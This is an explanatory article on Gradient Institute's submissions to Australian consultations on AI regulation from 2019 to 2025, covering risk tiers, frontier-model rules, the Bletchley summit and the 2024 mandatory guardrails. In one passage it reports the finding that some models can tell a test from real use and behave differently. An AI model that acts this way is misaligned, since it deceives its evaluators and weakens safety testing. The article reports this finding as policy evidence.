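# Gradient Institute's submissions to Australian government consultations on safe and responsible AI

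## Gradient Institute and the consultations it answered

Gradient Institute is an independent nonprofit in Sydney that researches the safety and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and advises governments and companies on using it responsibly. Since 2019 it has written to Australian government departments, the national human rights agency, a Senate committee and the Productivity Commission about how the country should govern AI, mostly in response to public consultations. Over that period, the question changed from which ethical principles AI systems should follow, which the government was asking in 2019, to whether Australia needed AI-specific laws at all, which was in dispute by 2025. The institute moved over the same years from warning generally against regulating the technology itself to calling for binding rules on the most capable models.

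### The institute and its money

Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, founded the institute with the insurer IAG and the University of Sydney. Australian Manufacturing reported at the launch that the institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, was Data61's director of engineering and design, and that its chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, had co-founded Ambiata, an IAG company.

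Gradient Institute develops algorithms, trains staff, audits other organisations' AI systems and gives technical advice on policy. Its *2025 Impact Report* describes a year of work that includes 45 education sessions and a method for analysing the risks when several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) work together inside one organisation. The institute sells no AI products and has no shareholders.

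Gradient Institute takes money from government and industry. The federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for its work on multiple agents, and the department's National AI Centre engaged the institute in July 2025 to help write official guidance for businesses. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for a programme for charities and is funding a public AI literacy project that began in January 2026. The institute is also a partner on two Australian Research Council grants. Smaller sums come from donors. Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023) describes a gift from Cadent, a technology studio, for a three-month student project on the misuse of language models. More recently, the Australian AI Safety Institute, the new government body that tests advanced models, commissioned its first publication from Gradient.

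The industry department has both received the institute's advice and paid for its research, and Google builds the kind of model the institute wants governments to regulate. Nothing in these arrangements shows that a funder shaped a submission, and an organisation trying to please Google would be unlikely to ask for binding rules on model developers. But the institute is "independent" only in the sense that it has no owners and no products to sell, since it does take money from government and industry.

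By its own count, the institute also co-wrote or influenced 80% of the AI guides for industry that the department published between 2019 and 2025. That figure combines co-authorship with influence of any size, and the guides are advice to business, so it is weak evidence about whether the submissions changed the law.

Caetano and Simpson-Young signed the 2019 and 2022 submissions. Lachlan McCalman and Caetano led a larger team for the most substantial submission, in July 2023. Simpson-Young and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino contributed to it, as did two outside experts who are fellows of the institute: Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Chris Dolman, who directed data and algorithmic ethics at IAG.

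### What force a submission has

Submissions to any of these consultations are advice that nobody in government is legally required to follow. The consultations differ in who reads the submissions and what those readers must publish afterwards.

A department usually opens a consultation while it is preparing a policy. It publishes a paper with questions, sets a closing date and accepts written answers from anyone. In its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law consultation*, for example, the Australian Treasury asked whether consumer law still suited AI products. Other government bodies can also respond. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) was a submission to the industry department, with the same standing as one from a charity or a bank. Officials then weigh the answers and ministers decide, but they don't have to reply to individual submitters.

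A Senate select committee is a parliamentary body that the upper house appoints to examine one subject, and it ceases to exist once it has finished. Its members come from rival parties. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists a Labor chair, Tony Sheldon, and a Greens deputy chair, David Shoebridge. Such a committee reads submissions, questions witnesses in public and publishes the transcript. Parliamentary privilege legally protects what witnesses tell the committee but not what they say outside the hearing, as the chair of a New South Wales inquiry into AI reminded witnesses in the NSW Parliament's *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2024). The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, but the government formally responds to them, sometimes slowly. The Senate committee published its AI report in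 November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) responded sixteen months later, in March 2026.

The Productivity Commission is the federal government's independent adviser on economic policy. The government sets the subject of each inquiry. The commission publishes an interim or draft report, takes comments on its draft recommendations and then delivers final advice, which ministers may accept or ignore. Submitters can therefore criticise specific proposals while the commission can still change them, which the other processes seldom allow. Gradient Institute (2025) did this, responding only to the AI chapter of the commission's interim report and the chapter's three draft recommendations.

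These differences affect how anyone could detect a submission's influence. A committee can quote a witness by name, and the commission can answer a critic in its final report. A departmental policy may match exactly what a submitter wanted without showing whether anyone read the submission.

These are Gradient Institute's confirmed submissions and appearances. The dates for 2019 and 2020 are when the institute posted the documents on its website.

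| Date | Recipient | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2019 | Department of Industry, Innovation and Science | Ethics framework for AI | Written |
| 25 May 2020 | Australian Human Rights Commission | "Human Rights and Technology" discussion paper | Written |
| 20 May 2022 | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Regulation of automated decision making and AI | Written |
| 26 July 2023 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia" discussion paper | Written |
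| May 2024 (hearing) | Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence | Opportunities and impacts of AI in Australia | Written, plus 45 minutes of evidence from Simpson-Young |
| 15 September 2025 | Productivity Commission | AI chapter of the interim report on data and digital technology | Written |

The full number is probably higher. Gradient Institute's impact report counts four government submissions in 2025 alone. It also counts four since July 2023 that argued for an AI safety institute, and names the Treasury among the recipients, but gives no titles or dates. The Treasury submission may have been to the consumer law review, but no document confirms this. For 2026, Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications* page lists reports, events and explainers among its recent items, but no new submission.

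### Three kinds of regulation, and two kinds of model

Much of the argument in these documents is about whether rules should apply to a sector, to the whole economy or to a particular technology. A driverless taxi illustrates all three. Vehicle safety standards and road rules determine whether it may carry passengers. These are sector-specific regulation because they apply to one field whatever technology is used in it, so they would also cover a taxi with a human driver. The driverless taxi also has a cabin camera and a system that chooses which passengers to pick up. Privacy law governs the footage, and anti-discrimination law forbids the operator to turn people away because of their race. Both are general regulation, which applies across the whole economy. A rule on how the manufacturer must train the steering software would be technology-specific regulation, because it applies to the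 AI itself.

McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) set out this three-way division in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* and cited the rules on making steam boilers and on recombinant DNA as older examples of law aimed at a technology.

The right kind of rule depends partly on the type of AI. Narrow AI does one job. A system that reads number plates can misread them, and one that detects credit card fraud can block honest customers or miss thieves, but the harm is limited to that job. McCalman and colleagues give the example that a fraud detector cannot recommend a bad diet. A regulator who knows the job can therefore list most of what might go wrong.

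Developers train foundation models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, on very broad data, and users then apply them to many tasks, including some the developers may never have thought of. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Under the definition the institute adopted, they could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A model can meet this definition without actually having such capabilities, as long as it is capable enough that it might.

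The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023), in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, a paper for a summit in Britain, counted the early, unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as a frontier model but not the version available to the public through ChatGPT. They said that the early version had given instructions for building a bomb when asked, and that the public version did not pose the same danger. Yet three months earlier the institute had argued that a dangerous ability may stay hidden in a model until somebody finds the right prompt. On that view, a released model's refusal to help is weak evidence that it cannot. A regulator using this definition would have to test what a model can be prompted to do as well as how it ordinarily behaves, and keep testing as models improved.

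### Early advice on ethics and discrimination

In 2019, Data61 drafted an ethics framework for AI and the industry department invited comment. In *Gradient Institute’s submission to the public consultation*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019) asked the government to keep its ethical principles separate from the technical and legal methods for carrying them out, so that the methods could change without requiring new principles. They also noted that the draft principles left out autonomy. A system could distribute its benefits fairly and still give people no choice about dealing with it.

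Their most distinctive request was that ethical requirements be stated mathematically. A computer pursues the mathematical objective it is given, and "be fair" is not one. A more usable instruction would be to set prices to maximise total profit, provided that the profit margins on men and on women differ by no more than 10%. Writing the rule out shows what must be given up to meet it, and sometimes shows that two fairness requirements cannot both be met. The mathematics does not determine whether 10% is the right figure, but someone has to choose a figure openly.

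Gradient Institute cited the example of Robodebt, a scheme in which the welfare agency Centrelink used averages to calculate debts automatically. Centrelink had not measured how wrong the averages could be, and many people received demands for far more than they owed.

A submission by Weatherall and Caetano followed in May 2020, responding to the Human Rights Commission's "Human Rights and Technology" discussion paper. The institute's announcement, *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission*, names the authors and the discussion paper but does not summarise their recommendations. The institute and the commission later worked with two consumer bodies and Data61 on the commission's *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, a technical paper on algorithmic bias, the tendency of some automated systems to treat groups of people unfairly.

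### The 2022 case against regulating the technology

Two years later the Prime Minister's department asked ten questions about automated decision making and AI, several of them about rules that might be holding back adoption. In Gradient Institute's *Response to Digital Technology Taskforce Issues Paper* (2022), dated 20 May, Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote that the main problem was instead a lack of systems to stop AI from doing harm. They added that if the government wanted more adoption, investment would do more than regulation.

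Caetano and Simpson-Young did find one area where unclear law was causing trouble. Anti-discrimination law forbids certain decisions on grounds such as gender, and organisations did not know how to turn that into instructions for a machine. Many deleted the gender column from their data. This fails because other columns carry the same information (occupation, for example, is a fairly good predictor of gender), and without the gender data an organisation finds it harder to correct for unfairness. Deleting the column can even leave the group it was meant to protect worse off. Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted lawmakers and technical experts to write guidance precise enough to put into code, and warned that this would be slow.

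Gradient Institute's own summary, *Policy submission on the regulation of AI and automated decision making*, highlights two major recommendations. One was to encourage a "mature risk management mindset" in government, business and charities. This meant checking whether each proposed use carried a small chance of catastrophe and, if so, controlling the worst case even if that reduced the best-case benefits.

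Gradient Institute also argued that regulation should generally govern how AI systems interact with the world rather than the technology itself. This was partly because technology changes faster than law, so rules about today's methods soon become outdated. The more fundamental reason came from the mathematics of cause and effect. If X can influence Z only through Y, and a regulator holds Y fixed, changes in X no longer affect Z. For a driverless car, X could be its inner workings, Y its behaviour on the road and Z the harm it does to people. A law that fixes acceptable behaviour on the road can leave the engineering to the manufacturer, who understands it better. Similarly, a law on software that matches people to jobs should require fair matches without specifying whether the software uses deep learning.

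The argument is logically sound, but it assumes that the regulator can specify and enforce Y, and that no harm can pass from X to Z by another route. The institute's own evidence on discrimination shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. Fair treatment was already a legal requirement, yet organisations still could not say what it required of an algorithm. The second assumption is reasonable for a car, but much less so for a general-purpose model whose range of behaviour nobody can list in advance, or for one that a thief could copy from the developer's servers before any regulator had set terms for its use.

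The submission also offered a rule of thumb for writing regulation that will work for the next ten years, which is to imagine being ten years in the past and ask which rule written then would still work today. This exercise favours durable concerns, such as manipulation or the lack of any way to appeal, over passing technical details. But it also screens out whatever is really new. ChatGPT appeared six months after the submission, and no one following this advice in May 2022 would have written a rule with it in mind.

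The institute had mixed views on the European Union's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act, then the leading foreign model. It agreed "wholeheartedly" that managing risk was the right approach, but opposed a law that broadly targeted AI as a technology.

In a footnote, the institute allowed for an exception where developing a technology might be unacceptable regardless of the setting, because some feasible use of it carried a material risk of catastrophe or human extinction. The institute named no such technology in 2022, but fourteen months later it named frontier models and made them the main subject of its next submission.

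## The 2023 submission: existing law for uses of AI, new rules for frontier models

On 1 June 2023 the industry minister, Ed Husic, released *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper in which his department asked the public 20 questions about governing AI. According to the policy library APO, the paper did not cover national security, purely military systems or the effects of AI on jobs. The department did not commit to a new law, but many of its questions concerned a "possible draft" of a scheme with preset risk tiers, modelled on the European Union's. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Calculated risk* (2023), thought the government would probably adopt something similar.

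### The three tiers

The department outlined the scheme in Box 4 of the paper and in an attachment. An organisation would assign its AI system to a tier according to how serious the system's effects could be, then apply the controls listed for that tier. Two other law firms' summaries, Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* and Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), describe the tiers as follows.

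| Tier | Effects | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor, and limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, chess programs, chatbots that direct consumers to services | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | First checks on a business loan applicant's credit, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, human involvement at meaningful points, frequent monitoring |
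| High | Very high, and systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | Impact assessment reviewed by outside experts, published explanations, external audits |

There is a good case for this scheme. The owner of a spam filter could see in a few minutes that few requirements applied, and a hospital could check the requirements for a surgical robot before buying one. A company working in several industries would have one list to follow. As Mallesons noted, the scheme would also let organisations use AI in risky settings where they could justify the risk, and it would resemble the rules of Australia's trading partners. Most importantly, the controls would apply before anyone was hurt. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) counted this as a main benefit in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, since the alternative is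 often to wait for harm and then for a lawsuit.

### A fraud detector under tiers and under existing law

McCalman and colleagues responded to the department on 26 July, dividing the risks of AI by cause. AI application risk comes from using a system in a particular setting, and depends as much on the setting as on the system. AI development risk is present in a model once it is built, before anyone applies it to a task. They argued that sector-specific and general regulation could control application risk, but that development risk needed technology-specific regulation. They objected to the tiers because the department proposed to control application risk with rules aimed at the technology.

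They gave two reasons why this would fail. First, risk has several dimensions, so a system can be very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation, and a single risk level hides the difference. Second, each control works only against particular risks. Under the department's scheme, context only decided a system's tier, and every system in that tier got the same list of controls, although the department had presented the scheme as suited to the context.

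A bank's system for detecting card fraud might wrongly block recent migrants more often than other customers because recent migrants send more money overseas. The bank would put the system in the low tier, since a blocked card is usually a brief and reversible problem. It would then do a basic self-assessment, which need not compare error rates between groups, and the discrimination would continue. An uncontrolled risk like this is the first result McCalman and colleagues predicted.

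Now suppose officials move all fraud detection to the medium tier. The bank must add human involvement, but staff can't examine every card payment in the second or so before it goes through, and somebody who reviews payments one at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across thousands of them. The requirement burdens the bank without helping the migrants. Privacy and anti-discrimination law already cover the same decisions, so the bank also faces duplicated and possibly conflicting rules. The bank may also be able to avoid the new requirements by replacing its machine-learning model with hand-written rules that block the same people, since those rules may not count as "AI".

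Existing law instead addresses the harm, so it doesn't need a definition of AI and also covers the hand-written rules. Anti-discrimination law forbids the unfair treatment whatever software produces it, and privacy law governs the bank's use of transaction data. McCalman and colleagues wanted consumer law reformed to set minimum standards for the quality of data-driven services. A regulator with technical help could then tell banks which error rates to compare.

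Relying on existing law works only if that law is clear and enforced. Gradient itself had emphasised for three years how little guidance anti-discrimination law gives people writing software. Weatherall and colleagues added that some harms from AI have no legal remedy in Australia, although they do in similar countries, and that enforcement often depends on overworked regulators. The migrant with the blocked card would also have to suspect discrimination before complaining about it.

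McCalman and colleagues had seen a draft of another submission, from a national research centre on automated decision-making. They described their view as consistent with it and referred readers to it for details. The final version, dated 4 August, gave "qualified support" to a risk-based approach, which was noticeably more favourable than Gradient's position. Weatherall led that submission and also contributed to Gradient's, so it was not independent support for Gradient's view.

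The research centre found several problems with the tiers. A cancelled welfare payment counts as reversible even if the recipient becomes homeless before it resumes. Organisations that assess themselves have a reason to understate their risks. The department had left out data quality and, in relying on human oversight, had overlooked evidence that a human reviewer can obscure a system's faults. But Weatherall and colleagues thought the tiers could be fixed. Regulations could presume that certain uses were higher risk, let an organisation argue for a lower rating, and require it to keep a record of its reasons for a later audit. They also noted that the EU's draft law sorted uses by risk and then required firms to identify the specific risks of a high-risk system and choose measures against them. If the law classed fraud detection as high risk, a similar duty would require the bank to look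 for discrimination. Gradient's objection is therefore convincing against a fixed list of controls for each tier, but much weaker against using tiers to decide who has to do a careful analysis.

### The case for regulating development

Most of the submission was about frontier models, whose risks the authors thought few people in Australia appreciated. They took the term from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that same month with contributors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The argument runs roughly like this:

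1. Developers make models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, and new capabilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as they do so.
2. Some of these capabilities are dangerous, meaning that they could cause death or serious and perhaps irreparable harm.
3. Tests can miss a dangerous capability, because nobody can read a model's abilities directly and nobody can try every prompt.
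4. If the capability exists, someone may eventually trigger it, by accident or on purpose.

McCalman and colleagues concluded that the only way to guarantee safe use by the public was to ensure that a model had no dangerous capabilities, which developers could do only while building it. In a footnote, they considered accepting only prompts that someone had already tested. That would be safe, but it would turn the model into a lookup table and make building it pointless.

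Gradient Institute wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that their models "pose no danger to public safety if released". Australia already treats some other technologies this way. Companies must put new medicines through preclinical and clinical trials before releasing them to the public, and laboratories must plan for the risks of a new genetically modified organism before starting work on it. Gradient Institute also wanted binding international agreements, because a pandemic or a large cyberattack would cross borders. It cited the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, as proof that countries can make such agreements work.

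The submission contained three recommendations:

1. **Existing regulation.** For each sector-specific and general regulation, the government should make sure that regulators are applying it to AI, assess whether they or practitioners need guidance, and determine whether AI creates new risks. Where it does, the government should identify those risks specifically and add suitable controls.
2. **A support body.** The government should form a body with technical and other expertise to help regulators do this. It could also advise the government on AI generally.
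3. **Frontier models.** The government should:
   - invest in safety standards and ways of verifying compliance, and offer them for use worldwide;
   - lead international coordination, for example by sponsoring a resolution at the UN General Assembly;
   - adopt national standards, verification and enforcement that fit the international response;
   - convene a body of experts to support this work, which could be the same body as in the second recommendation.

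### How well the premises have lasted

McCalman and colleagues relied on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) for their claim that capabilities can appear suddenly. The paper compared the scores of models of different sizes on the same tasks. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but performance jumped at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design, but PaLM, a much larger model, later passed the test without the changes they had suggested.

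Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers score models, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is correct. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill has grown steadily. Wei and colleagues had already conceded some of this, having found that a finer measure improved gradually on six tasks while the scores stayed near chance. They had also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, which offer no partial credit.

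Later experiments did not settle the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests using the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Even with this smoother scoring, performance rose sharply only after the model's training error fell below a certain point. Overall progress looks fairly regular, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted, for individual training runs, when a model would develop induction heads, an internal mechanism for continuing repeated patterns.

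So "suddenly" was too strong as a general description, but the argument depends only on the claim that nobody can list a model's dangerous capabilities in advance, and nothing in the newer work refutes that. An official who knows that next year's model will score higher overall still does not know whether it will be able to plan an attack on a power grid. Researchers could forecast induction heads because they already knew what to look for.

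The first premise has a different weakness in its emphasis on computing power. McCalman and colleagues wrote that buying more specialised chips was enough to keep improving models. Recent studies cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that models trained with similar amounts of computing differ greatly because of the further training developers do afterwards. A regulator who looked only at the size of the first training run would miss these differences.

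In July 2023 Gradient wrote that language models could already help people make chemical weapons and pandemic-class agents. Anderljung and colleagues, whose definition of frontier models Gradient was using, thought the models then in public use did not yet appear to have such dangerous capabilities. The main recent evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but how much this raises the real risk is still very uncertain because making a weapon also involves practical obstacles. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*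 mentions an AI agent that finished in the top 5% of teams in a major security competition in 2025, and criminals can now buy ready-made AI attack tools.

Later evidence has supported the third premise more than the others. In 2023 the worry was that testers would not think of the right prompt. Bengio and his co-authors report that some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, so a tester may ask the right question and still get a misleading answer. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), lists Gradient among the Australian contributors to the review, but it was one of many and the finding does not rest on its work.

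### Safeguards after development, and proof of "no danger"

Even if all four premises hold, it doesn't follow that control must come during development. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. These safeguards have improved, according to AAP, though they remain fallible.

Measures applied after release depend on the company keeping control of the model. Anderljung and colleagues cited Meta's LLaMA, which the company shared only with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, people had posted it on several websites. After a leak like that, the company can't monitor everyone who uses the model or withdraw it. Someone could also steal a model before its developer had released it to anyone. For a model that could do catastrophic harm, this is a strong reason to have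 some rules that apply before release.

It is not a reason to rely on those rules alone, because a finished model can gain abilities that its developer never saw. Users can train it further, connect it to other software or find better ways of prompting it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation at every stage, including monitoring after release and fresh risk assessments when new information appeared. McCalman and colleagues acknowledged that danger could grow after release, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that control "can only be done during development".

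The burden of proof raises a harder problem. If no test can rule out a hidden dangerous capability, as the third premise holds, no developer can demonstrate that its model poses no danger. Taken literally, the standard would ban every frontier model, which Gradient said it did not want. The submission also uses the term "acceptable risk threshold", which is more workable and closer to how regulators treat medicines. They approve drugs with known and sometimes serious side effects when the benefits are greater. But a drug trial tests a particular dose for a particular illness, whereas a frontier model has no fixed use to test. Gene technology is the better comparison, because its regulator controls how researchers do the work and does not require proof that the result is harmless.

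The Montreal Protocol shows that countries will accept binding limits on a useful technology. Those countries could name the chemicals they were limiting, an advantage that a treaty on AI would lack. In July 2023 nobody could say exactly which models were frontier models. McCalman and colleagues had criticised the tiers for depending on a definition of "AI", a word experts disagree on, but they admitted in footnote 34 that deciding whether a foundation model counted as a frontier model was "more ambiguous and requires effort". They proposed to settle the definition while writing the standards, and to apply some of the standards to all foundation models. Anderljung and colleagues also called their own definition too imprecise for regulation. They suggested starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of computing, a measure that later differences in training have made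 less reliable.

A developer could therefore try to stay just outside the definition, as the bank could with its hand-written rules. But in October 2023 Caetano and Simpson-Young could name the seven companies known to have frontier models or to be working towards them, and a regulator can examine seven companies one by one, which it can't do with every business that uses software. That will get harder as more developers catch up, and Caetano and Simpson-Young expected freely downloadable frontier models before long.

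Gradient also reintroduced something like tiers, since its global standards would set different controls for acceptable models according to "their assessed risk levels". The objection that risk has several dimensions applies here too, because a frontier model can be good at cyberattacks and poor at biology. To be consistent, the standards would have to match each control to a capability.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

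Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In their paper for the summit, dated 27 October, Caetano and Simpson-Young turned the call for international coordination into a specific plan. They proposed that countries, crucially including China and the United States, agree that they urgently needed a minimal deal on misuse and loss of control. A working group would then design a "lean international governance body" to write minimum safety standards for frontier models. Governments would still regulate companies, and the body would certify that each country's regulations met the standards.

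The 2023 submission argued that action was urgent partly because a company can make a model more capable by buying more chips, while making it safe takes research that money does not speed up in the same way. It also warned governments worried about growth that a disaster caused by AI could set back the promised economic benefits, as the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima set back the whole nuclear industry. The submission overstated the evidence when it said existing models were "proven" to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic. The 2026 review, published more than two years later, did not go so far.

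The paper is more sceptical of the AI companies than the July submission. Caetano and Simpson-Young thought it desirable that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had influenced the summit, since nobody knew the models better. But they warned that the companies might steer governments towards rules that kept out competitors and spared the companies from paying for harm, a risk known as regulatory capture. Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted independent experts and advocates of open-source AI in the working group, and legal liability for developing and releasing models as well as for using them. They thought Australia could broker an agreement because it had scientific expertise and less commercial interest in the outcome than the larger powers.

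Australia attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. This matched Gradient's diagnosis, but Gradient's paper was published only five days earlier and can have had little effect on a text that so many governments had to negotiate. The declaration imposed no binding duties and created no body to certify national rules. The countries at the summit also commissioned a shared scientific assessment, which began the series that includes the 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues. The Australian government published its interim response to the consultation in January 2024.

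## The 2024 guardrails proposal and the Senate inquiry

### The interim response

The 2023 consultation drew 510 submissions, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Senate committee's later report. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, released on 17 January 2024, the Australian Government accepted that existing rules did not sufficiently address AI in high-risk settings or frontier models. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards and to leave low-risk uses "largely unimpeded".

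The government found a consensus among submitters for a risk-based approach and kept it, but also listed their objections. Some had warned that categories would miss risks that depend on context and the unpredictable risks of frontier models, and that sorting risks this way was "reductive and ineffective". McCalman and colleagues had said much the same about preset tiers. The government promised more work on the criteria and appropriate safeguards for each category, but kept the structure Gradient had objected to.

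The main text of the response does not name Gradient. It quotes UNICEF and the industry group Insurtech Australia, and it bases a diagram of AI's harms on the submission that Weatherall led for the research centre on automated decision-making. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response*, adds that the government also cited a report on generative AI that the centre's researchers helped lead. The government's use of the centre's submission is therefore documented. The response only resembles Gradient's submission, and with 510 submissions, other people could easily have made the same points.

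The resemblance is stronger on frontier models. Gradient had complained that the 2023 discussion paper did not acknowledge the risks of these models, and six months later the government wrote of "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". But the Bletchley summit had taken place in between, and the Australian Government cited it, the submissions and its own internal work as sources of its conclusions. Its plans were also much weaker than the national standards and enforcement Gradient had asked for. It would support the shared scientific assessment, work with other countries on testing, and "consider" specific obligations for frontier models.

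Many submitters, including Gradient, had asked for an expert body on AI. The government set up a temporary one, and its 2024–25 budget provided for a permanent successor. Both were to advise the government on AI policy, including rules for high-risk uses. Gradient had also wanted the expert body to help existing regulators.

### Gradient's work inside the process

The temporary body was the AI Expert Group, and Simpson-Young was one of its 12 members. Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group* (2024) lists the others, who included Weatherall, so two of the six people who wrote Gradient's 2023 submission were in the group. The rest were mainly academics and lawyers. They included Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute, and Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, who also represented Australia on the panel overseeing the international scientific assessment.

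The group first met in February 2024 and was due to finish on 30 June. The government asked it to consider a definition of "high risk", options for mandatory guardrails, and legal ways of imposing them. These became the three main parts of a proposals paper published that September. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has confirmed that it developed the guardrails in consultation with the group.

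A place in the group gave Simpson-Young access that few submitters get, but it does not show what he argued for or whether anyone took his advice. The department credits the group as a whole, and Gradient claims only to have contributed expertise. Ministers had settled on a risk-based approach before they appointed the group, so its members could probably shape the definition and the guardrails more easily than the approach.

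Gradient also helped with guidance for businesses. It reported in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024) that its team "had input" into the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of recommended practices that the National AI Centre drew up after meeting specialists and industry in February and March 2024. In October 2025 the department released its Guidance for AI Adoption. Gradient probably contributed to this too, because the centre had engaged it three months earlier to help write guidance for businesses. This work suggests that officials trusted Gradient's technical judgement, but it is weak evidence that they shared its views on legislation, because neither document creates a legal duty.

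### The September 2024 proposals paper

The department opened consultation on the proposals paper on 5 September and closed it on 4 October. By 17 October it had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024), written for the law firm MinterEllison.

In the paper, the department argued that existing law was not enough. Lawmakers wrote many laws assuming that humans act and make decisions, which leaves it unclear who is responsible when software does. A person harmed by an AI system may also be unable to prove a claim because they cannot find out how the system worked. AI can spread harm quickly across an economy, and some of the harm may be catastrophic. The department therefore wanted duties that would apply before harm occurred.

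The duties would apply to "high-risk" AI, which the paper defined in two ways. For a system with a known use, the organisation would consider possible harm to people's rights, health and safety, and legal position, as well as harm to groups, the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then judge how severe and widespread the harm could be. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, because nobody could foresee every use or risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia made no specific recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, but it wanted clarity on several matters, including the paper's account of general-purpose AI.

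Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up a process for accountability and compliance, and publish it;
2. identify the system's risks and reduce them;
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that humans can oversee it and intervene;
6. tell people when AI is making decisions about them, talking to them or generating content;
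7. give the people affected a way to challenge the system's use or results;
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. go through an assessment certifying that they have complied.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, released at the same time, contained nearly the same list, but its tenth item was stakeholder engagement instead of certification.

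The department offered three ways of making the guardrails law. Under Option 1, Parliament would add them to existing laws one field at a time, such as financial regulation for banks and health regulation for hospitals. Under Option 2, a framework law would define high risk and the guardrails, but the guardrails would take effect through amendments to existing laws, and existing regulators would enforce them. Option 3 was a new AI Act that would apply directly across the economy.

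Gradient said it would make a submission on the paper, but searches for one found nothing.

### The guardrails and Gradient's 2023 objections

The 2024 proposals met some of the objections in Gradient's 2023 submission. The earlier scheme attached a fixed list of controls to each tier, whatever the system's actual risks. The guardrails were also a fixed list, but several required an organisation to work out what could go wrong with its own system and address it. Weatherall and colleagues had suggested a similar change in 2023.

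If the bank's fraud detector, which blocked recent migrants too often, counted as high risk, the bank would have to look for discrimination, test for it, and give blocked customers a way to complain. Under the 2023 tiers, a basic self-assessment would have been enough. But the bank itself would presumably be the one to decide, in most cases, whether the detector is high risk. The paper's principles direct it to consider people's rights, including freedom from discrimination. However, a bank that has never compared its error rates between groups has little reason to think it has a problem. It may therefore conclude that the detector is not high risk and never do the test that would have revealed the problem. A list of uses that always count as high risk would help if it included fraud detection.

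Gradient's complaints about duplicated rules and loopholes in the definition of AI still applied. Option 1 came closest to Gradient's preference for existing law, because lawmakers could have fitted the new duties to the old ones. But it would have put the same ten guardrails into every field, whereas McCalman and colleagues wanted controls chosen for each field's new risks.

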